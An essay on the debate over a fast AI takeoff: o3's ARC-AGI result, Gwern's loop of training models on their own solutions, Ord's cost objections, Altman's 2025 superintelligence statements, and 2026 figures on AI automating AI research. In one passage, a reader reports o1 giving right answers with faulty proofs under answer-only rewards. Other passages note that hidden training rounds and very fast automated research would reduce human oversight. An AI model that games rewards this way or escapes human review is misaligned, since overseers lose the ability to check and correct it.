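Kilpatrick had recent evidence that the method worked. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, ten days before his thread. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogged during the announcement, noted that outside safety testing was only starting for a smaller version and would start soon for the full model. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could test the company's claims at the time.

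The best-known result came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The AI researcher François Chollet created it in 2019 to test reasoning more than memory. Jones (2025) reports in *How should we test AI for human-level intelligence?* that o3 scored 87.5 per cent, when the best earlier AI score was 55.5 per cent. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". OpenAI also reported that o3 scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its chart included a lower figure of about 7 per cent, which was probably the score with a single attempt, though the company did not explain the difference. If so, most of the 25 per cent came from extra computation during the test.

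There were already reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC-type puzzles, so the puzzles were more familiar to it than they would be to a newcomer. In early January Chollet complained that people did not appreciate how simple the test was. He had designed it as the most basic test he could of the ability to handle new problems, so a system could pass it and still be far from AGI.

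The result was also expensive. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an online essay from the following weeks, put the cost of o3 at its highest setting at about $3,000 per puzzle. The essay was optimistic about this because the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year, a rate that would bring a $3,000 answer down to $3 in three years. But in April 2025 Ord (2025) noticed that the published cost of the cheaper o3 setting had gone from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and he presumed that the highest setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. Ord described this as a tenfold rise in price, but it was a revised estimate of what the original run had cost. If he is right about the highest setting, a hundred puzzles would have cost $3 million, and the cost per puzzle would take four years to fall to $3.

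o3's score matters more to Kilpatrick's argument than its cost, because a company trying to build superintelligence can pay $30,000 for an answer that is valuable enough. But o3 had improved greatly on puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check the result. His conclusion depended on the improvement continuing far past human level and extending to many other kinds of work.

### Reasoning as training data

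Kilpatrick did not explain in the thread how test-time compute would help a company with no products. Gwern (2025), a pseudonymous essayist, supplied a mechanism two weeks later. He argued that o1 was valuable to OpenAI largely because the company could train o1's successor on o1's solutions. If o1 works on a problem for an hour and follows four false leads before finding the answer, the company can delete the false leads and train the next model on the clean solution. That model has a better chance of going straight to the answer, so the company can use the hour of computation on a harder problem.

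In an invented example, a model that solves a certain type of problem 5 per cent of the time needs fifty attempts for a 92 per cent chance of success. The company trains a new model on the successes, which raises the rate to 40 per cent. The new model needs only five attempts for the same 92 per cent chance, which cuts the compute needed by nine tenths. Problems that the old model solved one time in ten thousand might now be practical to solve, and their solutions can go into the next round of training. The loop could therefore raise p, which test-time compute alone leaves unchanged.

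Gwern's argument had a precedent in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and its successors. Searching through possible moves gives better play than the network's first guess. Training the network to match the result of the search improves its first guess, and a search that starts from the improved network finds even better moves. After many rounds, the network became superhuman and needed little computation to run.

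If language models improve in this way, a company has a good reason to keep its best ones to itself, because the computing power it uses to answer customers' questions could be producing training data instead. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, and he thought outsiders might never see many of the intermediate models. He also doubted that the release brought OpenAI much training data, because by default the company did not train on what business customers typed. A company that makes its own training data from checkable problems does not need millions of users to supply it, though it still needs someone to pay for the computers. This answers part of Kilpatrick's original worry about the flywheel.

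Gwern did not think that OpenAI had built AGI or was about to. He was trying to explain why its staff had become so excited that January. He compared test-time search to a stimulant because it raises scores immediately but soon stops helping unless the underlying model improves. He also said that o1-style training might be a trick that raised test scores once, after which progress would return to its normal pace. To rule this out, he wanted to see skills carry over to tasks very different from those used in training.

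In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz thought the new approach would end up much like the old one, in which a company puts a great deal of computation into a large model and then uses it to make a smaller, better product. The main difference he saw was that companies could spread the work of generating solutions over many sites more easily than an ordinary training run, which might make it harder for governments to control AI through its computing power. Whatever they held back, the large companies did not give up products to pursue the loop, and they went on selling reasoning models in 2025 and 2026.

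### Ord's objection and the replies

Ord made the most detailed case that test-time compute would not take AI very far. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he saw some snake oil and some fad in the excitement, but also some possibility of a transformative moment. His later analyses were more sceptical. In October 2025 he tried to separate two effects of turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model (Ord, 2025). Reinforcement learning may make the model better at answers of the same length. It also makes longer answers worthwhile, and these cost more each time someone uses the model.

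To separate the benefit of training from the benefit of longer answers, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the results. He took the gap between the older model and the line, at the same answer length, as the benefit of training, and the rise along the line to the reasoning model's best score as the benefit of longer answers. Longer answers accounted for 82, 63 and 92 per cent of the total gain on three tests. Anthropic had not confirmed which model was the starting point, but Ord said a better starting model would only strengthen his conclusion.

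Ord then argued that reinforcement learning was a poor way to turn computing power into ability. In OpenAI's charts, increasing reinforcement learning about 10,000-fold brought the same improvement as increasing test-time compute 100-fold. Companies could ignore this at first because they were using so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total computation for training by only about 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Judging by a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI, its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord estimated that another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford.

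*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found Ord's framing useful but pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. A company that needs long and costly reasoning to reach a new level this year may reach the same level cheaply next year. Epoch AI also called the data on reinforcement learning thin, which is hard to dispute. Ord was working from a handful of published charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the most important one. Comparisons between successive models also mix up several changes, since a company may alter the starting model, the training and the test settings at once.

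Epoch AI's point about falling costs does not by itself refute Ord. Suppose each new level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, while the cost of any given level falls tenfold a year. A company that moves up one level a year will pay the same for its best answers every year, but if it moves up two, the cost of those answers will rise tenfold annually. Ord is talking about the newest abilities, and Epoch AI about abilities that somebody has already reached. A fast leap to superintelligence would involve several new levels in quick succession, so the cost of the newest abilities matters more for it than the price of last year's model.

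Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* had asked whether AI systems were completing longer tasks only because companies were paying more for each one. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also disputes Ord's account of the frontier. It argues that a longer task naturally takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. If an AI completes a one-hour job for $5 when a person would charge $100, and its successor completes a ten-hour job for $50 when a person would charge $1,000, the cost of the AI's work has risen tenfold but is still 5 per cent of the human price. In Redwood's view, the improvement comes from inference scaling only if that percentage rises.

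A second post by Redwood Research used data from METR, a group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The author found no increase in the ratio of AI cost to human cost across successive leading models, at the task length where each succeeds half the time. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of what a person would cost, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months. Ord, by contrast, had found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

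Redwood's comparison is the more useful one for judging whether AI is becoming too expensive to replace human work, and it goes against Ord. It is weaker evidence about whether progress will last, because the software tasks behind these figures mostly have answers that a program can check, and companies may have been using up cheap gains from reinforcement learning, as Ord had argued. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* of February 2026, he allowed for perhaps two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, with a smaller one in 2026, though it is too early to know whether he was right.

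### A slower takeoff or a hidden one

Even people who agree that test-time compute works draw opposite conclusions about the speed of takeoff. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that if companies use it mainly to answer customers' questions, the first human-level models would have less impact, because they may be too expensive to use widely. If a model did an engineer's work for $2,000 an hour, few firms would use it when an engineer costs $80. If the price fell tenfold a year, the model would still take about a year and a half to become cheaper than the engineer.

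High initial costs could also give people some warning. One argument in the discussion below *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that testers can give today's model a hundred times the usual computation and see roughly what its successor will do for everyone. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning.) If the model comes close to designing a biological weapon when asked, testers learn that the next one might succeed before anyone builds it. This works only to the extent that extra computation and better training produce the same abilities. The loop that Gwern described could take the successor well beyond anything the old model can do with more time.

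Companies could instead use the computation during training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report of October 2025, Ord writes that repeated rounds of this may speed up progress towards AGI, and that policymakers may know less about what the most advanced models can do. This would be much closer to a straight shot, because a company could go through ten rounds in private and the public would see only the last model, at a price that no longer reflected the cost of the earlier ones. Ord's objection about cost would then apply to the company's training budget, and customers would hardly notice it. His objection about reinforcement learning would still apply in full, because each round depends on training that turns solutions that took a lot of computation to find into lasting ability.

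### Answers that nobody can check

A reader who disagreed with Gwern asked where the feedback was supposed to come from. The rules of Go determine who has won, and tests show whether code runs, but there may be nothing comparable for a legal strategy, a history essay or a company plan. The reader had also seen o1 give the right final answer with a faulty proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Training that rewards only the final answer can produce this, because a right answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is sound or not.

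An imperfect checker helps a model much less than a perfect one. If the earlier model, which is right 5 per cent of the time, is paired with a checker that accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, fifty attempts will produce on average about 2.5 accepted answers that are right and 2.4 that are wrong. A user who picks one of these at random will be wrong almost half the time. More attempts will not help, because the proportion of wrong answers among those accepted will stay the same. If a company trains its next model on the accepted answers, nearly half of the training examples will be wrong.

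People have suggested ways around this, such as scoring a book summary by how well another model can reconstruct the book from it, or rewarding a simulation for predicting what really happens. But a summary crammed with names and dates could score well and still miss what the book is about. Laboratory science has a real test, but it is slow, and a model that proposes hundreds of experiments a day gains little from them if each takes months to carry out.

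Mowshowitz reported in January 2025 that the policy writer Dean Ball believed reasoning skills were already carrying over beyond mathematics, and that this had made Ball more open to regulation. Ord was still doubtful in the discussion of February 2026. He said that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree test-time compute, improves only some abilities, mainly those for which a program can verify success.

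Kilpatrick came to a similar view of where the gains appear, but was far more cheerful about it. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast recorded just after Google's 2026 developer conference, he said that AI's programming ability "does kind of feel like narrow superintelligence", but that this depended on how one measured it. He expected gains to come fastest where results are easier to verify, and named mathematics, finance and science as candidates. He said the likely outcome was a "jagged superintelligence", with several such fields reaching superhuman level before anyone had built AGI. This was much closer to saying that AI might have no human-level stage than what he had written in 2024, which was about a company that might skip products.

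His own forecasts show how one weak skill can delay a product. In October 2025 he posted that by the end of the year everyone would be able to make video games by describing them to an AI. When his interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether this had come true, he said "It feels close" and that he now expected it in 2026. The models could write the code but were not very good at drawing the small images that games use. A game that people want to play again also needs reliability and a little taste, and it is far easier for a program to test whether a game crashes than whether it is fun.

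Kilpatrick also returned to the flywheel, his original reason for doubting Sutskever's plan. When Huang said that few of her programmer friends seemed to be using Google's models, he replied that it is very hard to make a great model for long programming jobs without a product people use for them. Google had built one, Antigravity, and more than 100,000 Google engineers were using its models and giving feedback. The argument is strongest for long, messy work, where a developer cannot define a good result in advance and has to learn it from users.

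## OpenAI's superintelligence statements of January 2025

OpenAI already had the customers that Kilpatrick thought a laboratory needed, with more than 300 million people using ChatGPT each week. On Sunday 5 January 2025, less than a week after Kilpatrick's thread, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". These claims made the news, but they come near the end of an essay that mostly looks back on ChatGPT's first two years and the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023.

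The day before, Altman had posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side". The singularity is a supposed point when technology starts advancing faster than people can follow. Altman explained that the story could be about the idea that we live in a simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" in a 2005 book which, according to Fortune (2026), predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a near-merger of people and computers about sixteen years later, around 2045.

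Some of his staff wrote similar posts. In the best-known one, Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote early that month that he missed doing AI research back when "we" didn't know how to create superintelligence. In mid-January Gwern, whose argument about training on a model's own solutions was circulating at the time, relayed gossip about OpenAI. In a passage that Cyber Daily quotes, he wrote that several employees had been telling friends they were "both jazzed & spooked by recent progress".

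Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that fans took the OpenAI employees' teasers as a sign that the company had already made the breakthrough in secret, and that a post by an AI writer, evidently Gwern, had fed the rumour. Gwern himself did not believe the rumour.

People at OpenAI tried to lower expectations. Noam Brown, who works on its reasoning models, complained on social media of "lots of vague AI hype" and said that many research problems were still unsolved. On 20 January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again". He asked his followers to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!" and said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month.

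### A known route and a finished system

Altman's two statements are compatible. On 5 January he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and on 20 January he denied that it had done so. Mowshowitz had drawn the same distinction in *AI #99*, a few days before the denial. He wrote that OpenAI's employees were saying they knew how to build a superintelligence and would soon be able to, not hinting that they already had one. He left readers to decide how much to believe them.

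Even the narrower claim is strange, because nobody had built AGI. An engineer who knows how to build a bridge has usually seen others built the same way. Altman's "know how" must be closer to a forecast that OpenAI's existing methods, with more computing power and more work, would be enough to build it. Such a forecast can be well informed and still fail at a step nobody has reached yet.

It also depends on what Altman meant by AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME pointed to OpenAI's usual definition, a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and gave the example of managing a complex coding project from start to finish. This is a much higher standard than the one the OpenAI employee had applied to o1 a few weeks earlier, when he said the company had already achieved AGI. Altman gave neither a definition nor a date for superintelligence.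 He wrote only that it could speed up science far beyond what people can do alone, and that "in the next few years" everyone would see what OpenAI saw.

Fortune attributed to *Reflections* the remark that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". The remark actually comes from an essay Altman had published in September 2024, and three thousand days after that would be December 2032. A reader who took it as part of the new announcement would have thought that Altman had attached a timetable to his claim to know the route.

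Altman committed himself to the opposite of Sutskever's plan. He repeated in *Reflections* that the best way to make AI safe was "iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world", so that society could adapt and the company could learn from use. OpenAI was aiming at superintelligence while selling what it built on the way. Altman did not claim that the step from AGI to superintelligence would be short, or that AI would skip the human-level stage. He treated AGI as a problem close to being solved, which makes superintelligence seem closer but gives no reason to think it is.

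### How much an insider's word is worth

Mowshowitz thought the laboratories' staff were biased but sincere and well informed, and he advised his readers to take their claims "both seriously and literally". Altman had played down o3 by joking that people would be stunned by it for ten minutes, wonder what was for dinner, and ten minutes later complain that it was slow and that OpenAI should hurry up with o4. Mowshowitz treated this as evidence too, reasoning that if o3 had been much better than outsiders thought, Altman would hardly have predicted that they would get bored with it.

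Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI, was more interested in what everyone else should do. According to Mowshowitz, Mollick pointed out in *Prophecies of the Flood* that people at all three major laboratories had recently begun saying loudly that they were close to AGI and knew how to build it. He thought society was unprepared even for the AI it already had. Mollick had also publicised a pilot trial in Nigeria in which six weeks of after-school tutoring with GPT-4 raised students' results by about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly two years of ordinary progress there. The trial was small in scope and had no full paper yet. The best part of Mollick's case is that, if results like that hold up, schools have a reason to prepare whether or not Altman is right about AGI.

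His other point, that several laboratories agreed, is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose a reader starts with a one-in-five chance that a route to AGI is known, and thinks a laboratory is twice as likely to announce a route if one is known as if none is. One announcement raises the chance to one in three, and three independent announcements would raise it to two in three. But the laboratories hire from each other, use similar methods and compete for the same investors, so their announcements may not be independent. If the second and third laboratories are only keeping up with the first, the chance stays at one in three.

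In *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term that lumps together quite different technologies, and they describe language models as machines for extruding text. In their view, talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or frightened, makes such products look powerful and draws attention away from present harms to workers and the public. On this account, a company would announce that superintelligence was near whether or not it was, so the announcement is no evidence that it is.

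That would be grounds for setting aside Altman's testimony, but it would not settle the question of AGI. A company with every reason to exaggerate can still be right, so anyone who discounts its word has to look at what its systems do. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, looked at them and expected the same failures, including invented facts and faulty reasoning, to persist through 2025. He had published a list of dated predictions before *Reflections* appeared.

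### Who gained from the claims

OpenAI had a good deal to gain from excitement about superintelligence. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that its founders had not known they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". The day after he asked his followers to calm down, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Chatbot subscriptions at 2025 prices could not recover such a sum, so investors had to believe in something much bigger. The excitement also helped OpenAI's employees promote its new reasoning models, which Fortune noted they were doing at the time.

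Altman had raised expectations and then lowered them before. A year earlier, The Algorithmic Bridge had complained that he said in 2023 that AGI was "gonna be wild" and then told journalists at Davos it would change the world "much less than we think". The newsletter saw this as deliberate management of public sentiment.

In January 2025, a prominent AI enthusiast who posts as Chubby made a similar complaint in a long open letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #101*. Chubby called it an insult to blame the community for the hype when Altman himself had written about the singularity and about superintelligence in a few thousand days, and his employees had discussed on X how to control an "enslaved god". Mowshowitz had no quarrel with Altman's post but thought that it could have been better worded and that the need for it illustrated Chubby's complaint. The letter suggests that some of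 the people who had believed OpenAI most readily felt misled.

Some reactions to Altman's statements gave him a reason to understate AI's effects. When he said that advancing AI might require "changes to the social contract", the investor Marc Andreessen answered "Absolutely not", and others took the remark as a threat to their liberties. Mowshowitz thinks such reactions are why Altman feels forced to play down how much AI will change. If so, Altman's public statements may err in either direction, because he has reasons to exaggerate how close the technology is and to minimise what it will do to people.

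The timing favours exaggeration, though, because a chief executive gets money and attention when he makes the claim but suffers for it only if people later agree that it was false. Altman gave no date for superintelligence, so people might never agree that his claim was false.

Departing staff gave better evidence of sincerity. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, said when he announced his departure in late January that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development, according to Fortune (2025). He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working towards human goals. He would have had no reason to be terrified if he had thought the talk of AGI was just marketing. But he did not say that OpenAI knew how to build a superintelligence, so his statements are stronger evidence of the mood inside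 the company than of Altman's claim.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the sincerity of Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He said he had asked Amodei at Davos that month why he kept working on AI if he really thought its risks were about as large as its benefits, and he called Amodei "a little two-faced". Mowshowitz thought this was a very good question and answered that others will build AI anyway, so a worried person may prefer to be among the builders. That answer is coherent, but anyone who simply wants to build AI could give it too, so an outsider can infer little about a person's beliefs from their continuing to work on AI.

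Even if Altman and McAleer meant every word, they could still be wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who had no model to sell, reviewed his own record that January and found he had been too optimistic about AI agents handling routine computer tasks by the end of 2024. The Manhattan Project's physicists were also wrong about one of their bomb designs, though no outsider knew more than they did. They had two designs in which a gun fired one piece of nuclear material into another. They were so sure of the uranium version that they never tested it before its use, and it worked. They were just as sincere in counting on the plutonium version, until measurements in 1944 showed that the reactor-made metal would set itself off too early, and they had to turn to a completely different design.

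Someone working at OpenAI in January 2025 could see unreleased models and early results from the next round of training, which gave them a real advantage in predicting the next six months. Predicting that the same methods would lead to superintelligence required extrapolating well beyond those models and results, so an employee's advantage over an informed outsider was much smaller. People who doubt the methods are also less likely to take a job at OpenAI.

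### "The Gentle Singularity"

Five months later, Altman restated the claim in much stronger terms. In January he had been unsure which side of the singularity we were on, but *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else and thought it could now see most of the path ahead.

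The rest of the essay is milder than its opening. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back. But Altman also wrote that progress was "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, exactly as exponential growth does. If an ability doubles every year and stands at 100 today, it was at 12.5 three years ago and will be at 800 in three years. Today's 100 will then look as low as 12.5 does now. The curve has the same shape everywhere, so it has no point at which takeoff starts.

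Growth reaches a true singularity only if each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process can do that, but growth could follow such a path for a while, and people could reasonably debate when the speed-up began. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and would probably feel manageable, but also that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month.

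Altman called the present situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because researchers were using AI tools to build better AI. He said this was different from a system rewriting its own code autonomously. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, defined the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated debate on social media. In the headline, new research was described as backing Altman. Under Kahn's definition, Altman's opening is bolder than his own explanation of it. When Altman spoke of the singularity again in 2026, a critic writing for the University of Sydney turned Altman's distinction between AI-assisted research and autonomous self-improvement into an objection, observing that models help to produce training data and write code, but people start every round of training and no model edits its own weights as it runs.

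That is true of the systems the critic described, and Altman had conceded most of it in 2025. But the speed of takeoff depends more on how much of the work people still do. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, a decade of research would take a year. To finish it in a month, people could do no more than 1/120 of the work. The two speeds Altman mentions together are therefore very different claims. The second leaves almost nothing for human researchers to approve, correct or wait for, including experiments that take weeks to run.

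His evidence for a speed-up was that scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive. In January, Nate Silver, the American forecaster, had estimated his own gain at 5 per cent. Both figures are people's impressions of their own work in different jobs, without measurements to support them.

The newsletter Faster, Please! read Altman's essay as a message to an anxious public and set it beside Amodei's recent warning that AI might push unemployment to 20 per cent. Altman admitted that "whole classes of jobs" would go, but expected people to find new things to do, as they had after the industrial revolution. The newsletter was broadly sympathetic, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was unsympathetic. It compared Altman's statements to "hustles" and "pitches",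 allowed that he might believe them, and summed up the essay as a claim that AI is all upside. That summary is unfair, because Altman puts solving alignment first and distributing superintelligence widely second, though by Adler's account nobody had solved alignment.

Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* disputed Altman's picture of a gentle singularity. Altman had remarked that life with AI was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Mowshowitz replied that this was because most people didn't know what AI could already do and hadn't tried it. Scams, floods of fake accounts and big gains in productivity were all possible, he argued, but still rare. If he is right, 2025 was calm because of how people used AI, and that calm is little evidence of how smoothly the technology will improve or what will happen once people catch up with it.

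### The predictions for 2025

In the only dated prediction in *Reflections*, Altman wrote that AI agents "may" begin to "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Because Altman wrote "may", his statement cannot turn out to be false, but one can still ask whether what he described happened.

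Agents started the year poorly. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, that January, and a review of Devin, an agent sold as a software engineer, found it less useful in practice than tools that help a human programmer. By June Altman was declaring success. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that programming would never be the same. Altman and others judged that the first half of his January prediction had come true in programming, which was reasonable, since coding agents spread quickly in 2025. But he no longer mentioned the second half, about the output of companies, which mattered more to economists. It remained unproven, and it is far harder to show that agents changed companies' output that year.

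Marcus did well on his safer predictions. He had written that various failures would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and they did. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce, probably less than 5, and it replaced far less than either. Mowshowitz had objected in advance that such predictions were too easy. The predictions of continued failures gave no magnitude, so a single embarrassing error would confirm them. On jobs, the economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be a large effect over time but tiny compared with losing a tenth of all jobs in a year. Marcus also said that agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. Mowshowitz agreed, but added that most people are unreliable in this sense too and that agents could still be useful.

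The outcomes of Marcus's riskier predictions were less clear. He doubted that a model at the level people expected of GPT-5 would appear in 2025. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August, and users disagreed about whether it deserved the name. Mowshowitz had predicted that a model at that level would appear, and that AI companies would beat the stock market. Nvidia and Alphabet easily beat the market, but Amazon and Meta trailed it.

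None of this shows whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI, as it claimed. A system that still invents facts in December can lead directly to one that doesn't, but the method may also produce nothing more advanced than an agent that writes good code. Marcus was predicting that old faults would persist for twelve months, while Altman was describing where OpenAI's work was heading, so they could both be right about 2025.

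Altman made slightly firmer predictions in a later essay. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. OpenAI's research claims this year bear on the first prediction.

Altman became more certain about superintelligence and, if anything, more patient. In *Ten years*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, he wrote that daily life did not feel all that different from a decade before and that OpenAI now had "a shot" at succeeding in its mission. He also thought OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within ten more years, by the end of 2035. His earlier estimate of a few thousand days had pointed to about 2032, but only as a possibility. In July 2026 he told an interviewer that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about "what is the next thing" after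 superintelligent AI.

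## Claims in 2026 that AI is speeding up its own development

Kilpatrick's case for a leap to superintelligence depended on models doing better when they reason for longer. By the middle of 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing that progress could speed up even if longer reasoning stopped improving results, because their models did a growing share of the work of building the next ones. Good had described this loop in the 1960s, and in June 2025 Altman still called the existing version "larval".

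The 2026 argument grew out of Gwern's loop, in which a model's solutions became training material for its successor, but people still designed the training and wrote most of the code for it. In the 2026 version, the model also writes the code, runs the experiments and proposes some of them. AI research suits this because a program can check much of it, unlike a legal strategy or a history essay. For example, a program can time a training run before and after a change.

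Better coding agents made the argument credible to many people. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later, calling them "alien tools".

But useful tools don't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of the same facts. Some observers see the start of Good's loop, while others compare the use of AI in research to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Programming languages helped people write better programming languages without causing runaway progress. Which reading is right depends on how much faster research now goes and whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

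### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, reports the company's measurements of its own work. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's software counted the lines it could attribute to Claude but missed some, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated, so people probably wrote less than the figure suggests.

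The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. Even an eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research as a whole by much less. If a researcher spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, the whole job goes about one and a half times as fast, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. It already applies at Anthropic, where staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

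In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Other figures come from tests of research skill. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The multiples depend on how wasteful the starting program is, so a real training run is unlikely to go 52 times faster. Comparing the models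 is more informative and shows a very large improvement in eleven months on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

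Judgement is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, models won only about 20 per cent.

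The 64 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If researchers chose well at nine moments in ten, one who always took the model's suggestion would do better about 24 per cent of the time. The rise between November and April is evidence of improvement, though one Anthropic model was grading another.

To the objection that choosing what to work on may matter most, Favaro and Clark answer that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. This is a good answer if present methods lead to superintelligence. Sutskever thinks their gains will dwindle, and if he is right, automating the routine work will only bring companies to the limits of those methods sooner. Anthropic allows for this in the first of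 its three possible futures, in which progress stalls until somebody has a new idea, but considers it unlikely.

Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second future, in which AI does most of the work while people set the direction. AI builds its own successors only in the third. The company wrote that it was "not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable. Scientific American reported that Anthropic claimed AI might be "on the cusp" of recursive self-improvement, which makes it sound closer than the company had said.

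### The September figures

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing the work with only high-level supervision by a person. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the starting figure as 1 per cent in March. The share rose very fast by either account, but it does not measure how much faster research became. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

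Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI measured its agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure includes all the time agents run, whether or not they make progress.

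OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each completed task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a great deal too.

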